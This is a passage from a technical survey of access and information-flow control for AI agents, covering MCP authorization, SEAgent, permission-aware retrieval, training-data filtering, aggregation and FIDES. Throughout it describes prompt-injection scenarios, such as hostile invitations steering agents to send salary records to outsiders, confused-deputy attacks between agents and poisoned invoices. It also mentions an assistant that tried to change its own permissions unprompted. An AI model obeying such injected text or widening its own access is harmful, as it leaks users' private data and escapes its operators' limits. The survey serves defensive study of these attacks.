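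4. The client adds the new scope to those it has already requested and asks for a token that covers both.
5. If the worker agrees, the client repeats the call with the new token.

The pattern is older than the July text; Model Context Protocol (2025) lists it among the changes of November 2025. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the July revision clarified that clients should keep their earlier scopes when they ask for more. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), tokens should be short-lived, and servers must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass a client's token to another service.

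When an agent starts with narrow permissions, it can ask the user for more access instead of being wrongly refused, but the user then has more requests to approve. The Model Context Protocol gives servers some freedom to reduce the number of requests, and its *Security Best Practices* recommends that a server ask for related scopes together. It also warns that people may decline a prompt that lists too many scopes, in which case the task stops.

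The client's opening request may be broad, because if the server specifies no scope in its first refusal, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only basic scopes, but the guide lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and programs that run tools on the user's computer take their credentials from that computer instead.

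Step 4 can add permissions to a token, whereas attenuation removes them. The client requests all the scopes it has requested so far, plus those the refused call needs. After ten items in Task B, the token may hold every permission that any of the ten needed. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of a user who grants an administrative scope when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes a production database, and the token still permits the call. The protocol has no standard way for the server to check whether the user is still there.

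A hostile invitation can also trigger this process. If it led the agent to call a salary tool on an MCP server, the server would refuse the call, and the client would normally ask the worker to grant `salary:read`. The protection then depends on the worker noticing that summarizing meetings doesn't require salary data.

### What the protocol leaves out

MCP scopes don't describe the purpose of a task. With `mail:send`, the agent in Task A can write to the manager or the outsider, and the server receives an equally valid token either way. The server can apply stricter rules of its own, but the protocol doesn't give it the worker's request. Apelblat's *The role of intent in securing AI agents* describes two agents that use the same cloud services, one meant only to observe and the other to make changes. If both receive the same broad access, the observer can make changes too.

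Rich Authorization Requests, a related OAuth standard, lets a client request permission for one action on one resource, such as viewing one dashboard. MCP's core text lists neither this standard nor Token Exchange among the standards it builds on.

MCP also doesn't account for chains of agents. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), which covers the protocol's near-final version, explains that the token identifies the client and not the agent behind it, so a server couldn't distinguish between two hundred agents in one application. If one agent asks another to call a tool, the server receives a valid token from its immediate caller but has no record of who started the chain. Tigera sells a product that fills these gaps, but the protocol's text supports its description of them.

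### Mandatory access control for several agents

An alternative is to control the whole chain from outside through mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines every access and neither users nor programs can override it by passing on their own permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents such a system, called SEAgent.

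They define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. If *T* now stands for that set of actions, an agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action *τ* with

*τ* ∉ *T*

Tool calls and messages to other agents both count as actions. By this definition, an agent can escalate its privileges without exceeding its user's permissions. The clerk's assistant does this when it opens the salary records during Task A.

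Ji and colleagues derive five routes of attack from their model:

- A malicious user enters the instruction directly.
- A tool returns text that contains it.
- A database that the agent searches for background information contains it.
- Another agent sends it in a message, which is the confused-deputy attack between agents.
- An untrusted agent from a third party takes the forbidden action itself.

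The fourth route matters for Task A if one agent reads the calendar and another sends mail. The calendar agent has no mail tool, but after reading the outsider's text it can ask the mail agent to send the salary records. The request comes from another agent in the same system, so a check of only the last step finds nothing unusual.

Nobody knows the smallest set of actions in advance, so SEAgent can't check *T* directly and instead relies on security attributes that someone assigns to each agent, tool and database. While the agents run, SEAgent records a graph of where each agent got its information and what it did next, including across several rounds of conversation. Policies describe paths through the graph and specify whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. For Task A, a policy might block any path that runs from an outsider's text, through any number of agents, to the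 mail tool. The policy would need an exception for the manager's address to let the summary through.

In tests on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, SEAgent reduced attack success to 0% for injections in tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. Ji and colleagues describe its false-positive rate (how often it wrongly flags legitimate actions) as very low in most scenarios. They report that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, had a false-positive rate of up to 20% on tasks with several tools and reduced task success by up to 34%. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. In tests with several agents, it raised the success rate by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens.

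These results are promising, but Ji and colleagues tested security on AgentDojo and usefulness on two other benchmarks, API-Bank and AWS. A policy strict enough to block every attack on AgentDojo might also block legitimate AgentDojo tasks, and tests on the other benchmarks would not reveal this.

SEAgent's design also assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. The assistant in Biometric Update's test tried to change the permissions with no hostile input, after reading only a tester's remark about a deadline. A policy might still have blocked it, but tests built from attacks don't show how often SEAgent would catch an agent that was only trying to help.

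## Restricting stored data, search indexes and training data

The salary database in Task A checks permissions every time someone requests a record. The same salaries might also appear in a memo that a search system has copied into its index, or in files that the company used to train a model. Where the salaries appear determines how precisely an administrator can limit access and how quickly they can withdraw it.

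| Where the data sits | Smallest part that a check can withhold | When someone loses permission |
|---|---|---|
| Database read on request | One row or one field | The next query leaves the data out |
| Search index | Usually one document or passage | The old permission may apply until software updates the index |
| Model weights | The whole model, or a separately trained part of it | Someone has to retrain the model or stop the person using it |

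Precise control usually preserves more of an assistant's usefulness. If an administrator can withhold only the salary field in a personnel file, the assistant can still look up the employee's job title and phone number. If the administrator has to withhold the whole file, the assistant loses access to all three.

### Databases read on request

With row-level security, the database limits which rows of a table each user's query can reach. An administrator writes a condition once, and the database adds it to every query. For example, an assistant working for a team leader might send this query:

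```
SELECT name, salary FROM staff
```

The database would then run it as:

```
SELECT name, salary FROM staff WHERE team_leader = CURRENT_USER
```

A hostile invitation cannot make the assistant leave out the condition, because the database adds it after the model writes the query. The rule depends on the team leader's identity, so it fails if the assistant connects through a service account that all staff share.

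*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for systems that search documents, concludes that late permission checks are much riskier than early ones. It cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security cut leaks between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The numbers alone are weak evidence, since a system that leaks in 0.2% of queries has about a 13% chance of no leaks in 1,000 queries. The better reason to trust row-level security is that the database never returns the forbidden rows.

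Some questions need several checks. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), on agents that query company databases, separates three:

- **Entity:** May this user access the person or customer that the question is about?
- **Data:** May the user's role access this part of the business and this source?
- **Field:** Which details should the system mask?

The paper places all three outside the language model and recommends checking permissions before the agent offers the user a choice of matches. If someone asks about "the Morgan contract" and the agent replies, "Do you mean Morgan Foods or the planned purchase of Morgan Steel?", the agent has already revealed the secret purchase.

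A database applies its current rules to each query, so a rule change takes effect at the next query. The database has no control over records that the agent has already read. Restricting those records requires labels that stay attached to the data.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most company knowledge is in documents, and a user rarely knows which one contains the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. It works like this:

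1. Software splits each document into passages, often called chunks.
2. A small model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The software stores the vectors in an index.
4. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too and finds the closest chunks, perhaps the top ten.
5. It adds those chunks to the model's context, and the model writes an answer.

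The index contains a copy of the documents, and the permissions on the originals protect that copy only if the software copies them too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may read claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It describes three ways to enforce this:

- **Metadata filtering:** Each chunk carries a label that says who may read it, and the search takes account of the label.
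- **Post-retrieval filtering:** The search covers everything, and software removes the forbidden chunks before the model receives them. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because a single failure in the filter exposes the chunk.
- **Separate namespaces:** Restricted documents go into an index of their own. This gives strong isolation but means storing shared documents more than once and merging results from several searches.

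The book's example system combines all three. It filters by metadata, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate namespace.

Labels normally apply to whole documents or passages. If a ten-page project report has one paragraph on pay, a document label either hides the whole report or reveals the paragraph. A language model could in principle make finer distinctions, but it makes more mistakes than a comparison of labels. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to judge whether a role should have access. It was right 85% of the time, with an F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken detections, of 0.89. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. The survey also cites a confidentiality filter that missed about a quarter of what it should have caught when users left project names out of their questions.

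Exact checks depend on correct labels. The same survey found that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong, and a company that has shared folders carelessly for years may well have that many wrong labels.

### Filtering after the search

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can make answers worse. Let *s* be the share of documents a user may read and *k* the number of results the model should receive. If permission has nothing to do with relevance, filtering the top *k* results leaves, on average:

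*k* × *s*

To keep *k* on average, the search has to fetch:

*k* / *s*

If a user may read 20% of the documents, filtering the top 10 search results leaves two on average. About 11% of searches leave none (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), even if the index contains plenty of relevant documents the user may read. Fetching 50 results leaves ten on average, but about 44% of searches would still leave fewer than ten. The software would have to fetch about 75 to leave at least ten in 95% of searches.

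| Share the user may read | Left from a top-10 search, on average | Number to fetch to keep 10, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Companies restrict documents by subject, so the share of relevant documents a user can read usually depends on the query. An engineer who asks about their own project can probably read most of the closest matches. If the same engineer asks about pay policy, most of the closest matches may be confidential, and a public page on pay bands might rank fortieth.

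*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing the share of permitted items near the query with the share in the whole collection. All three systems tested missed more of the correct results when permitted items were scarce near the query. The filters selected films and reviews by rating or number of votes, which on average had almost no relationship to the text. Company permissions are probably more strongly related to the text, so the simple formula may be a poor guide to how many results a company's search should fetch.

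Fetching more items also takes longer. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a separate benchmark, found that methods that filter after searching tended to slow down more than other methods as the share of qualifying items fell.

### Filtering before or during the search

The software can instead work out which documents the user may read and search only those. If it compares the question with every permitted document, it finds the ten best matches among them. For a user who may read 20% of a million documents, that takes 200,000 comparisons per question.

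Large systems avoid this with approximate indexes, which are faster but may miss some matches. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to others near it. A search starts at one vector and follows the links towards the question, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Engineers measure the search's accuracy by recall, the fraction of the true top results it returns.

A permission filter interferes with this search. If the software skips forbidden vectors, it may lose the only path to a permitted one, but if it searches through them, they can fill the candidate list. Amanbayev and colleagues explain that when a filter excludes about 90% of items, a standard HNSW search fills most of its list with vectors it cannot return, and recall drops sharply.

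*RACORN* (2026) tested search under very strict filters. When 1% or less of the items qualified, two existing methods designed for filtered search, ACORN-1 and NaviX, could not reach a recall of 0.9 at any setting. At 0.1%, their recall stayed below 0.03, so they missed nearly all the permitted items they should have returned. Standard HNSW kept its recall, but its delay grew in proportion to 1/*s*. At 0.1%, the fastest method was to compare the question with every permitted item, which was 6 to 238 times as fast as the paper's own method at a recall of 0.9. This assumes the system already has the list of permitted items and does not have to check every label first.

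Milvus, a widely used vector database, switches search methods according to the filter. Amanbayev and colleagues found that it keeps forbidden vectors in a separate list, where they can guide the search without taking places from permitted ones. When the filter excludes more than 93% of the items, Milvus stops using the graph and compares the question with every remaining item, which typically takes 1 to 5 milliseconds and misses nothing. As a result, Milvus cannot match the top speeds of systems that let recall fall. The researchers also tested pgvector, which often used an approximate search even when an exact one would have taken about as long and found everything.

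A company can also build a separate index for each role, containing only the vectors that role may read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculated that these indexes would hold 5.3 to 15.1 times the original data in their three test collections, because many roles share the same documents. Their compromise groups documents by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit.

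They tested recall on a million image vectors, including searches for something outside the role's own permitted data, much like the engineer's question about pay:

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Separate index for each role | At least 0.99 |
| Han and colleagues' grouped indexes, with about 10% extra storage | At least 0.99 |
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | Down to 0.90–0.93 |
| ACORN-1 | Below 0.40 |

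The permissions were synthetic, so results could differ at a real company. Still, the findings suggest that per-document permissions need not reduce accuracy much if engineers design the index around them. For users who are allowed to read more than 80% of the collection, Han and colleagues search the shared index and filter the results, since few will be forbidden.

Revoking access is harder in a search index than in a database. When an employee changes jobs, the company may only need to update that person's roles, but when a document becomes confidential, the software has to relabel every chunk of it. Han and colleagues add that removing a role's vectors from a shared graph can break the graph's links and force a complete rebuild. Until the index is updated, searches may use the old permissions. One protection is to check the few chunks a search returns against the current permissions of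 the original documents, so the weakest of the three methods is useful as a second check.

### When the missing documents go unnoticed

A search that leaves out documents, whether because of permissions or low recall, gives the model a shorter list with no indication that anything is missing. Suppose ten customers have complained about a product, and three of the complaints are in a folder that only the legal team can open. A sales manager asks how many customers complained, and the assistant answers seven. Everyone has followed the access rules, but the number is wrong and the manager has no reason to doubt it.

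*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests AI systems on "authorization-limited evidence", where the user may read only some of the documents needed for a complete answer. Its 72 tasks are based on investigating a company before a deal, auditing compliance and responding to security incidents. Each task includes the complete answer, the best answer from the documents the user may read, and a description of the gap between them. Tallam compared systems that silently remove forbidden documents with systems that also report the gap, and found silent removal "catastrophically unsafe" in all three settings. Reporting the gap eliminated answers that falsely appeared complete, and the systems could still do useful work. These results come from baselines supplied with the benchmark, so they are better evidence about the two designs than about how often commercial assistants mislead people.

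Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested whether models say, without being told to, that the material they were given doesn't fully answer a question. Each of the 30 cases asked a question with three parts and usually gave the model material on only one or two of them. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material would cover only the first two. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the runs included an extra sentence instructing the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover something.

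| Model | Uncovered parts answered with an unsupported claim | The same, with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 6% |

The extra sentence had a small downside for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material covered. The models also sometimes gave more definite answers than the material supported, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers in the table, including its own. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the same answers, it found unsupported claims in 2% and 9% of uncovered parts even with the extra sentence. It also found that the models had added something to 17% and 19% of the covered parts.

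This was a small pilot by one researcher, and the gaps were not caused by permissions. They were also easier to notice, because the model could compare the question with the material and see that one part had no answer. In the complaints example, the seven visible complaints look like a complete answer. Instructing the model to stay within the material would not help, because the material supports the answer "seven".

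*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) explains the error with a distinction from database theory. Under a closed-world assumption, a fact missing from the records is taken to be false, while under an open-world assumption it is unknown. If the company's complaints register is complete, a customer who does not appear in it has not complained. That conclusion no longer follows once a permission filter has removed some entries, but the model receives the same kind of list either way.

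The software that applies the filter should therefore report the gap. It could add a line such as "Some matching documents are not available to this user", which the model can pass on. But an employee who searches for "redundancies in the Leeds office" and sees this line has learned much of the secret, and can repeat the search for other offices. A standing notice that the answer covers only documents the user can open would not reveal whether a matching document exists, though users may soon stop reading it.

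A more useful compromise is for the assistant to say what data is missing when the existence of that data is not secret. *Beyond Document Retrieval* discusses questions that cover both permitted and forbidden data. The sales manager presumably knows that the legal team handles some complaints, so the assistant can safely say that its count leaves out legal cases. In Task A, if the assistant cannot open a private meeting, it could tell the manager that the summary leaves out one private appointment, so that the manager does not take the summary as an account of the whole week.

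### Why weights cannot enforce permissions

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a company trains a model on its documents, each document changes many of the weights slightly, and many documents affect the same weights, so there is no separate record of the pay memo that an administrator could label. The model also uses the same weights to answer every user. If the payroll clerk can use it to find out what the sales director earns, the junior employee may be able to as well.

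The company could instruct or train the model to answer only the clerk, but this would influence what the model writes, not restrict the information it can draw on. A check outside the model could screen the answers, but it would have to recognise the salary in any wording. The company also cannot easily remove the memo from the model later. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to suppress particular knowledge in a trained model, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes existing methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. Retraining without the memo would work, but it would be far more expensive than deleting a row from a database.

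*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes Permissioned LLMs, an approach that tries to build permissions into a model's weights by training a separate adapter for each access domain, such as payroll or engineering. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software loads on top of a shared model. Ordinary software can check the user's permissions and load only the adapters they allow, so a question from an employee without payroll access never runs through the payroll weights.

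This is real access control, because the forbidden weights are absent, but it is coarse. An adapter trained on the payroll files makes all of them available to anyone allowed to use it, and revoking one file means retraining the adapter. For users with several kinds of access, the company has to either combine adapters, which may not work as well as training on all the data together, or train one for each combination. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. A search index with permissions is more practical for documents that change often or have many different readers.

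*Permit* (2026) tries to apply permissions while the model is writing, by changing its internal representations according to the user's access. *Permit* argues that document filters offer little assurance about how a model uses the information it receives. That criticism is fair, but the model still has access to the information when its output is steered, so this method seems better suited to supplementing a filter than replacing one.

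### Filtering hazardous material from training data

A developer who cannot restrict access to what a model has learned can leave the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text related to biological threats. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot put a check between such a model and its users.

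They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from everything and others from filtered text. The filter had two stages:

1. Software looked for technical terms from a list and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of documents.
2. A small model trained on examples labelled by experts read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

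The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first, or 8.42% of the main training text. In the final phase of training, the strict filter removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%, so the second stage kept nearly half of the flagged documents. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and in one format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests that included general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within a few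 hundred.

These results are encouraging about filtering's effect on usefulness, with two reservations. The models were small and deliberately not competitive with the best of their size, so the tests could not show whether filtering would affect the more advanced abilities of a larger model. Filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses, and it does so before anyone knows who will use the model, so vaccine researchers lose that knowledge along with attackers.

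Filtering training data also does not stop a model from using information it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, made the models much worse at using the summaries. However, no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

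This limit could be an advantage when a company runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The vaccine researcher would regain the knowledge through the model's context, and the provider could control access by person and by document, which it could not do if the knowledge were in the weights.

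### Aggregation

Even with perfect permissions on every record, someone can combine several permitted reads to learn something they may not read directly. This is called aggregation. Suppose that a company hides individual salaries but lets all staff see the size and average pay of each team. An employee asks an assistant for the figures before and after a new colleague joins:

| Month | People in the team | Average salary |
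|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | £50,000 |
| July | 6 | £52,000 |

If nobody else's pay has changed, the new colleague earns:

(6 × £52,000) − (5 × £50,000) = £62,000

Checking each request separately doesn't stop the assistant from working out a salary from two averages. The employee is allowed to read both June's average and July's, so both requests pass. The salary never appears in a request or a result, and the assistant calculates it only after the last check. The administrator could write a rule against reading both averages, but 20 tables have more than a million possible combinations of two or more.

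People could always do such calculations, but agents make them easier because an agent can search and compare many sources in minutes, even if its user doesn't intend to uncover a secret. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, describes a hypothetical sales assistant that may not access personal data. When asked to find customers who are likely to cancel, the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories, all of which it may read, and produces a list of specific people. The title overstates the case, because access control still keeps the assistant from reading names and card numbers.

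*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, also warns that models can infer sensitive facts from harmless fragments spread across documents. It describes systems that check permissions again and filter out particular people or organisations before the text reaches the model. This could help with the sales assistant, whose sources refer to individual customers, but not with the salary, because neither average mentions the new colleague.

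To catch the salary calculation, a system would need a record of everything the agent has read and a limit on what the agent may learn in total. Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and list them as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. They separate the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where information came from and where it can go. Narrowing each agent's permissions does not solve aggregation, because aggregation concerns the record of information.

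A strict limit would also block ordinary work. If the system refused to show July's average to anyone who had read June's, a finance manager could not write a monthly report. The limit would still not stop an employee who wrote down June's figure and asked for July's in a new conversation, unless the record covered every conversation and agent the employee used.

The company could instead make the data less precise. If it rounded average salaries to the nearest £5,000, both months would show £50,000, and the new colleague's salary could be anything from £22,500 to £77,500. But unless the company gave the finance manager access to the exact figures, the manager would not see that average pay had risen by £2,000.

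## Restricting where data may flow after it is read

An employer can also let an agent read sensitive data, such as salary records, and restrict what it does with that data afterwards. Security researchers call this information-flow control. It determines whether anything the agent has read may influence an action or leave the company through one, whereas access control determines whether the agent may open the records at all.

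Controls on flow can permit more work at the same level of protection. Suppose the payroll clerk's assistant must never send salaries outside the company. With controls on reach alone, the employer has to remove either the salary database or outside mail. Let *R* be the set of runs that read salaries and *M* the set of runs that write to outside addresses. Removing the database spoils every run in *R*, and removing outside mail spoils every run in *M*. A flow control interferes only with the runs in

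*R* ∩ *M*

If 30 of 100 runs read salaries, 25 write to outsiders and 2 do both, the flow control affects only those 2 runs. Blocking all salary reads would affect 30, and blocking all writes to outsiders would affect 25. Permissions derived from the user's request can be just as precise, but somebody has to set them before the agent reads anything. A flow control is applied when the agent acts, and by then the software has a record of what the agent has read.

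Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a real attack in which an outsider opened an issue in a public code repository asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both could copy the private information into a public comment. A flow control blocks public posts once the agent has read both untrusted text and private data. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can carry on without asking anyone.

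### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the mathematics of restricting information flow in conventional programs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same idea to agents. Its software gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

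The labels form a lattice, which for this purpose means that some labels are stricter than others and that any two labels have a join. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data derived from two documents gets the join of their labels:

| Label | Document *x* | Document *y* | Anything derived from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
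| Permitted readers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {B, C} |

For sources, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For readers, the join is the intersection of the two sets:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A summary of documents *x* and *y* may reveal something about each. Because A may not read *y* and D may not read *x*, only B and C may read the summary. As an agent reads more, the set of permitted readers can shrink but never grow.

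The calculation can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. In another example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

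### Trusted action and permitted flow

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. A wrapper around each tool attaches labels to the data that the tool returns.
2. When the software adds a result to the context, the context's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's label.
3. The model proposes a tool call, which inherits the label of the whole context because nobody can reliably tell which part of the text influenced the model.
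4. Ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool, and runs or refuses the call.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a call may run only if the model chose it in a context free of untrusted data. Under the permitted-flow policy, a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and the message goes to the set *P*, the condition is:

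*P* ⊆ *S*

Permitted flow alone limits the damage from a prompt injection, because the data cannot go directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, but the injection can still steer the agent. Trusted action alone allows data to reach new readers only when no untrusted text could have prompted the decision to send it, so Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended to share the data.

In the tests, sending an email had to satisfy only one of the two policies. Making a payment had to satisfy trusted action, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The looser rule for email is useful because people often want to tell a colleague something the colleague couldn't previously read.

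Task A shows what happens when an agent reads everything directly. Costa and colleagues take an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and the same rule could apply to invitations:

| Meeting | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Monday | Worker, manager, Ana |
| Wednesday | Worker, manager, Ben |
| Thursday | Worker, outsider |

Only the worker is in all three sets. Emailing salary records to the outsider violates the permitted flow policy, and it also violates the trusted action policy because the outsider's text is in the context. But the summary for the manager violates both policies too, so they block the task as well as the theft.

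### The cost of taint

Researchers call this spread of labels taint. One untrusted result taints the whole context, and every later call inherits the taint. Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo by adding policy checks to a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context. These are the shares of tasks it completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

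| Setting | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The checks reduced the number of completed tasks by at least half in every setting except travel. Travel avoided this loss because many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text. Task B would also do badly, because reading the to-do list taints the context, and the room booking and the invoice would then both need approval.

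*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an extreme case called label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up carrying every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests using labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Costa and colleagues mention another approach: finding the messages that influenced a reply and regenerating it from those messages alone, so that the new reply needs only those messages' labels. Both approaches try to measure influence inside a language model, which is much harder than comparing two labels.

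### Hidden variables and an isolated model

FIDES mostly avoids taint by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner refers to stored results, called variables, only by name, and an isolated model without tools reads them, as in the earlier four-step plan for Task A.

Labels improve on the pattern by letting a system hide data selectively. FIDES hides a piece of data only if adding it would make the context's label stricter. For Task A, it could show the planner the start times that the calendar system generated and hide the descriptions that outsiders can write.

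The software also labels each argument of a call separately. The planner's decision to send the summary is made in a trusted context, and the manager's address comes from the staff directory. Only the body of the email is untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted decision and recipient but accepts an untrusted body lets the summary go out without approval.

Hostile text can still affect what the isolated model writes. One AgentDojo attack is meant to make the agent urge the user to visit a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, because the attack neither changes the agent's actions nor reveals confidential data. The text still keeps its untrusted label, and an application could show that label to the user.

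Hiding data also has practical drawbacks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a guide to using FIDES, notes that the developer pays for a second model call and that the main agent works from summaries instead of the original text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the related system CaMeL to several agents, describes another drawback. CaMeL's planner writes a program to process a tool's result before the tool has run, so it needs the result's format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, so the researchers had to add it. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

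Isolating a model may not require removing all its tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted data keep its tools, because the labels restrict its later calls. In Task B, such a model could read the list and check which rooms are free, but the policy would still block a payment.

### Answers limited to a few options

The planner in Task B has to learn something about the list before it can choose an action. FIDES can let it learn a little by limiting the form of the isolated model's answer. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting:

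1. The planner reads the emails into a hidden variable.
2. It asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and the software forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the isolated model to put the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

FIDES records the type of the answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. The type matters because an answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. That is 1 bit for yes or no and 2 bits for a choice of four, too few for an attacker to encode an instruction such as "find the salary records and send them to this address".

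For Task B, the isolated model could sort each item into "book a room", "pay an invoice", "send a file" or "something else". The planner would then have a known action for most items and could take the details from hidden variables. Items sorted into "something else" would remain undone unless the planner read them.

A short answer doesn't make the details safe. An attacker could add an invoice with their own bank account. The isolated model would correctly answer "pay an invoice", and the account number would travel in a hidden variable. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a version of trusted action that checks how the model chose the call but ignores the labels of the arguments. If a company combined that version with these short answers, the payment would pass. A stricter policy that required a trusted account number would stop the payment, but would also stop every genuine invoice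 whose account number appears only in the list.

### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic planner and 21 on FIDES without policy checks, and none with them. Some of the 21 succeeded because FIDES lets the planner open a hidden variable when it needs to, and without the checks, nothing prevented the planner from following instructions inside.

That zero depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successes against FIDES with policies. The researchers read the runs and rejected such results, because the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the policy blocked the call, when the policy allows the action, or when only the wording of an answer changed. They also labelled a field untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a company would not know in advance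 which fields attackers will write to.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four settings:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With its checks on, FIDES completed more tasks overall than the basic planner, by about 8 percentage points on GPT-4o and 16 on o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On travel tasks, however, FIDES did worse than the basic planner, by 32 points on GPT-4o and 7 on o1.

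With checks off, any loss comes from the added variables and isolated queries. Costa and colleagues report a loss of 6.3 points on o1, the figure they give in their summary of the findings. The loss on GPT-4o was 23.7 points, because the model often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With checks on, FIDES had a task completion rate 34 points lower than an unprotected basic planner on GPT-4o and 23 points lower on o1, so they understate the overall loss of utility when they call it modest.

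Many of the remaining failures were by design. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks the resulting payment. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner still fetched a list of channels, which tainted its context.

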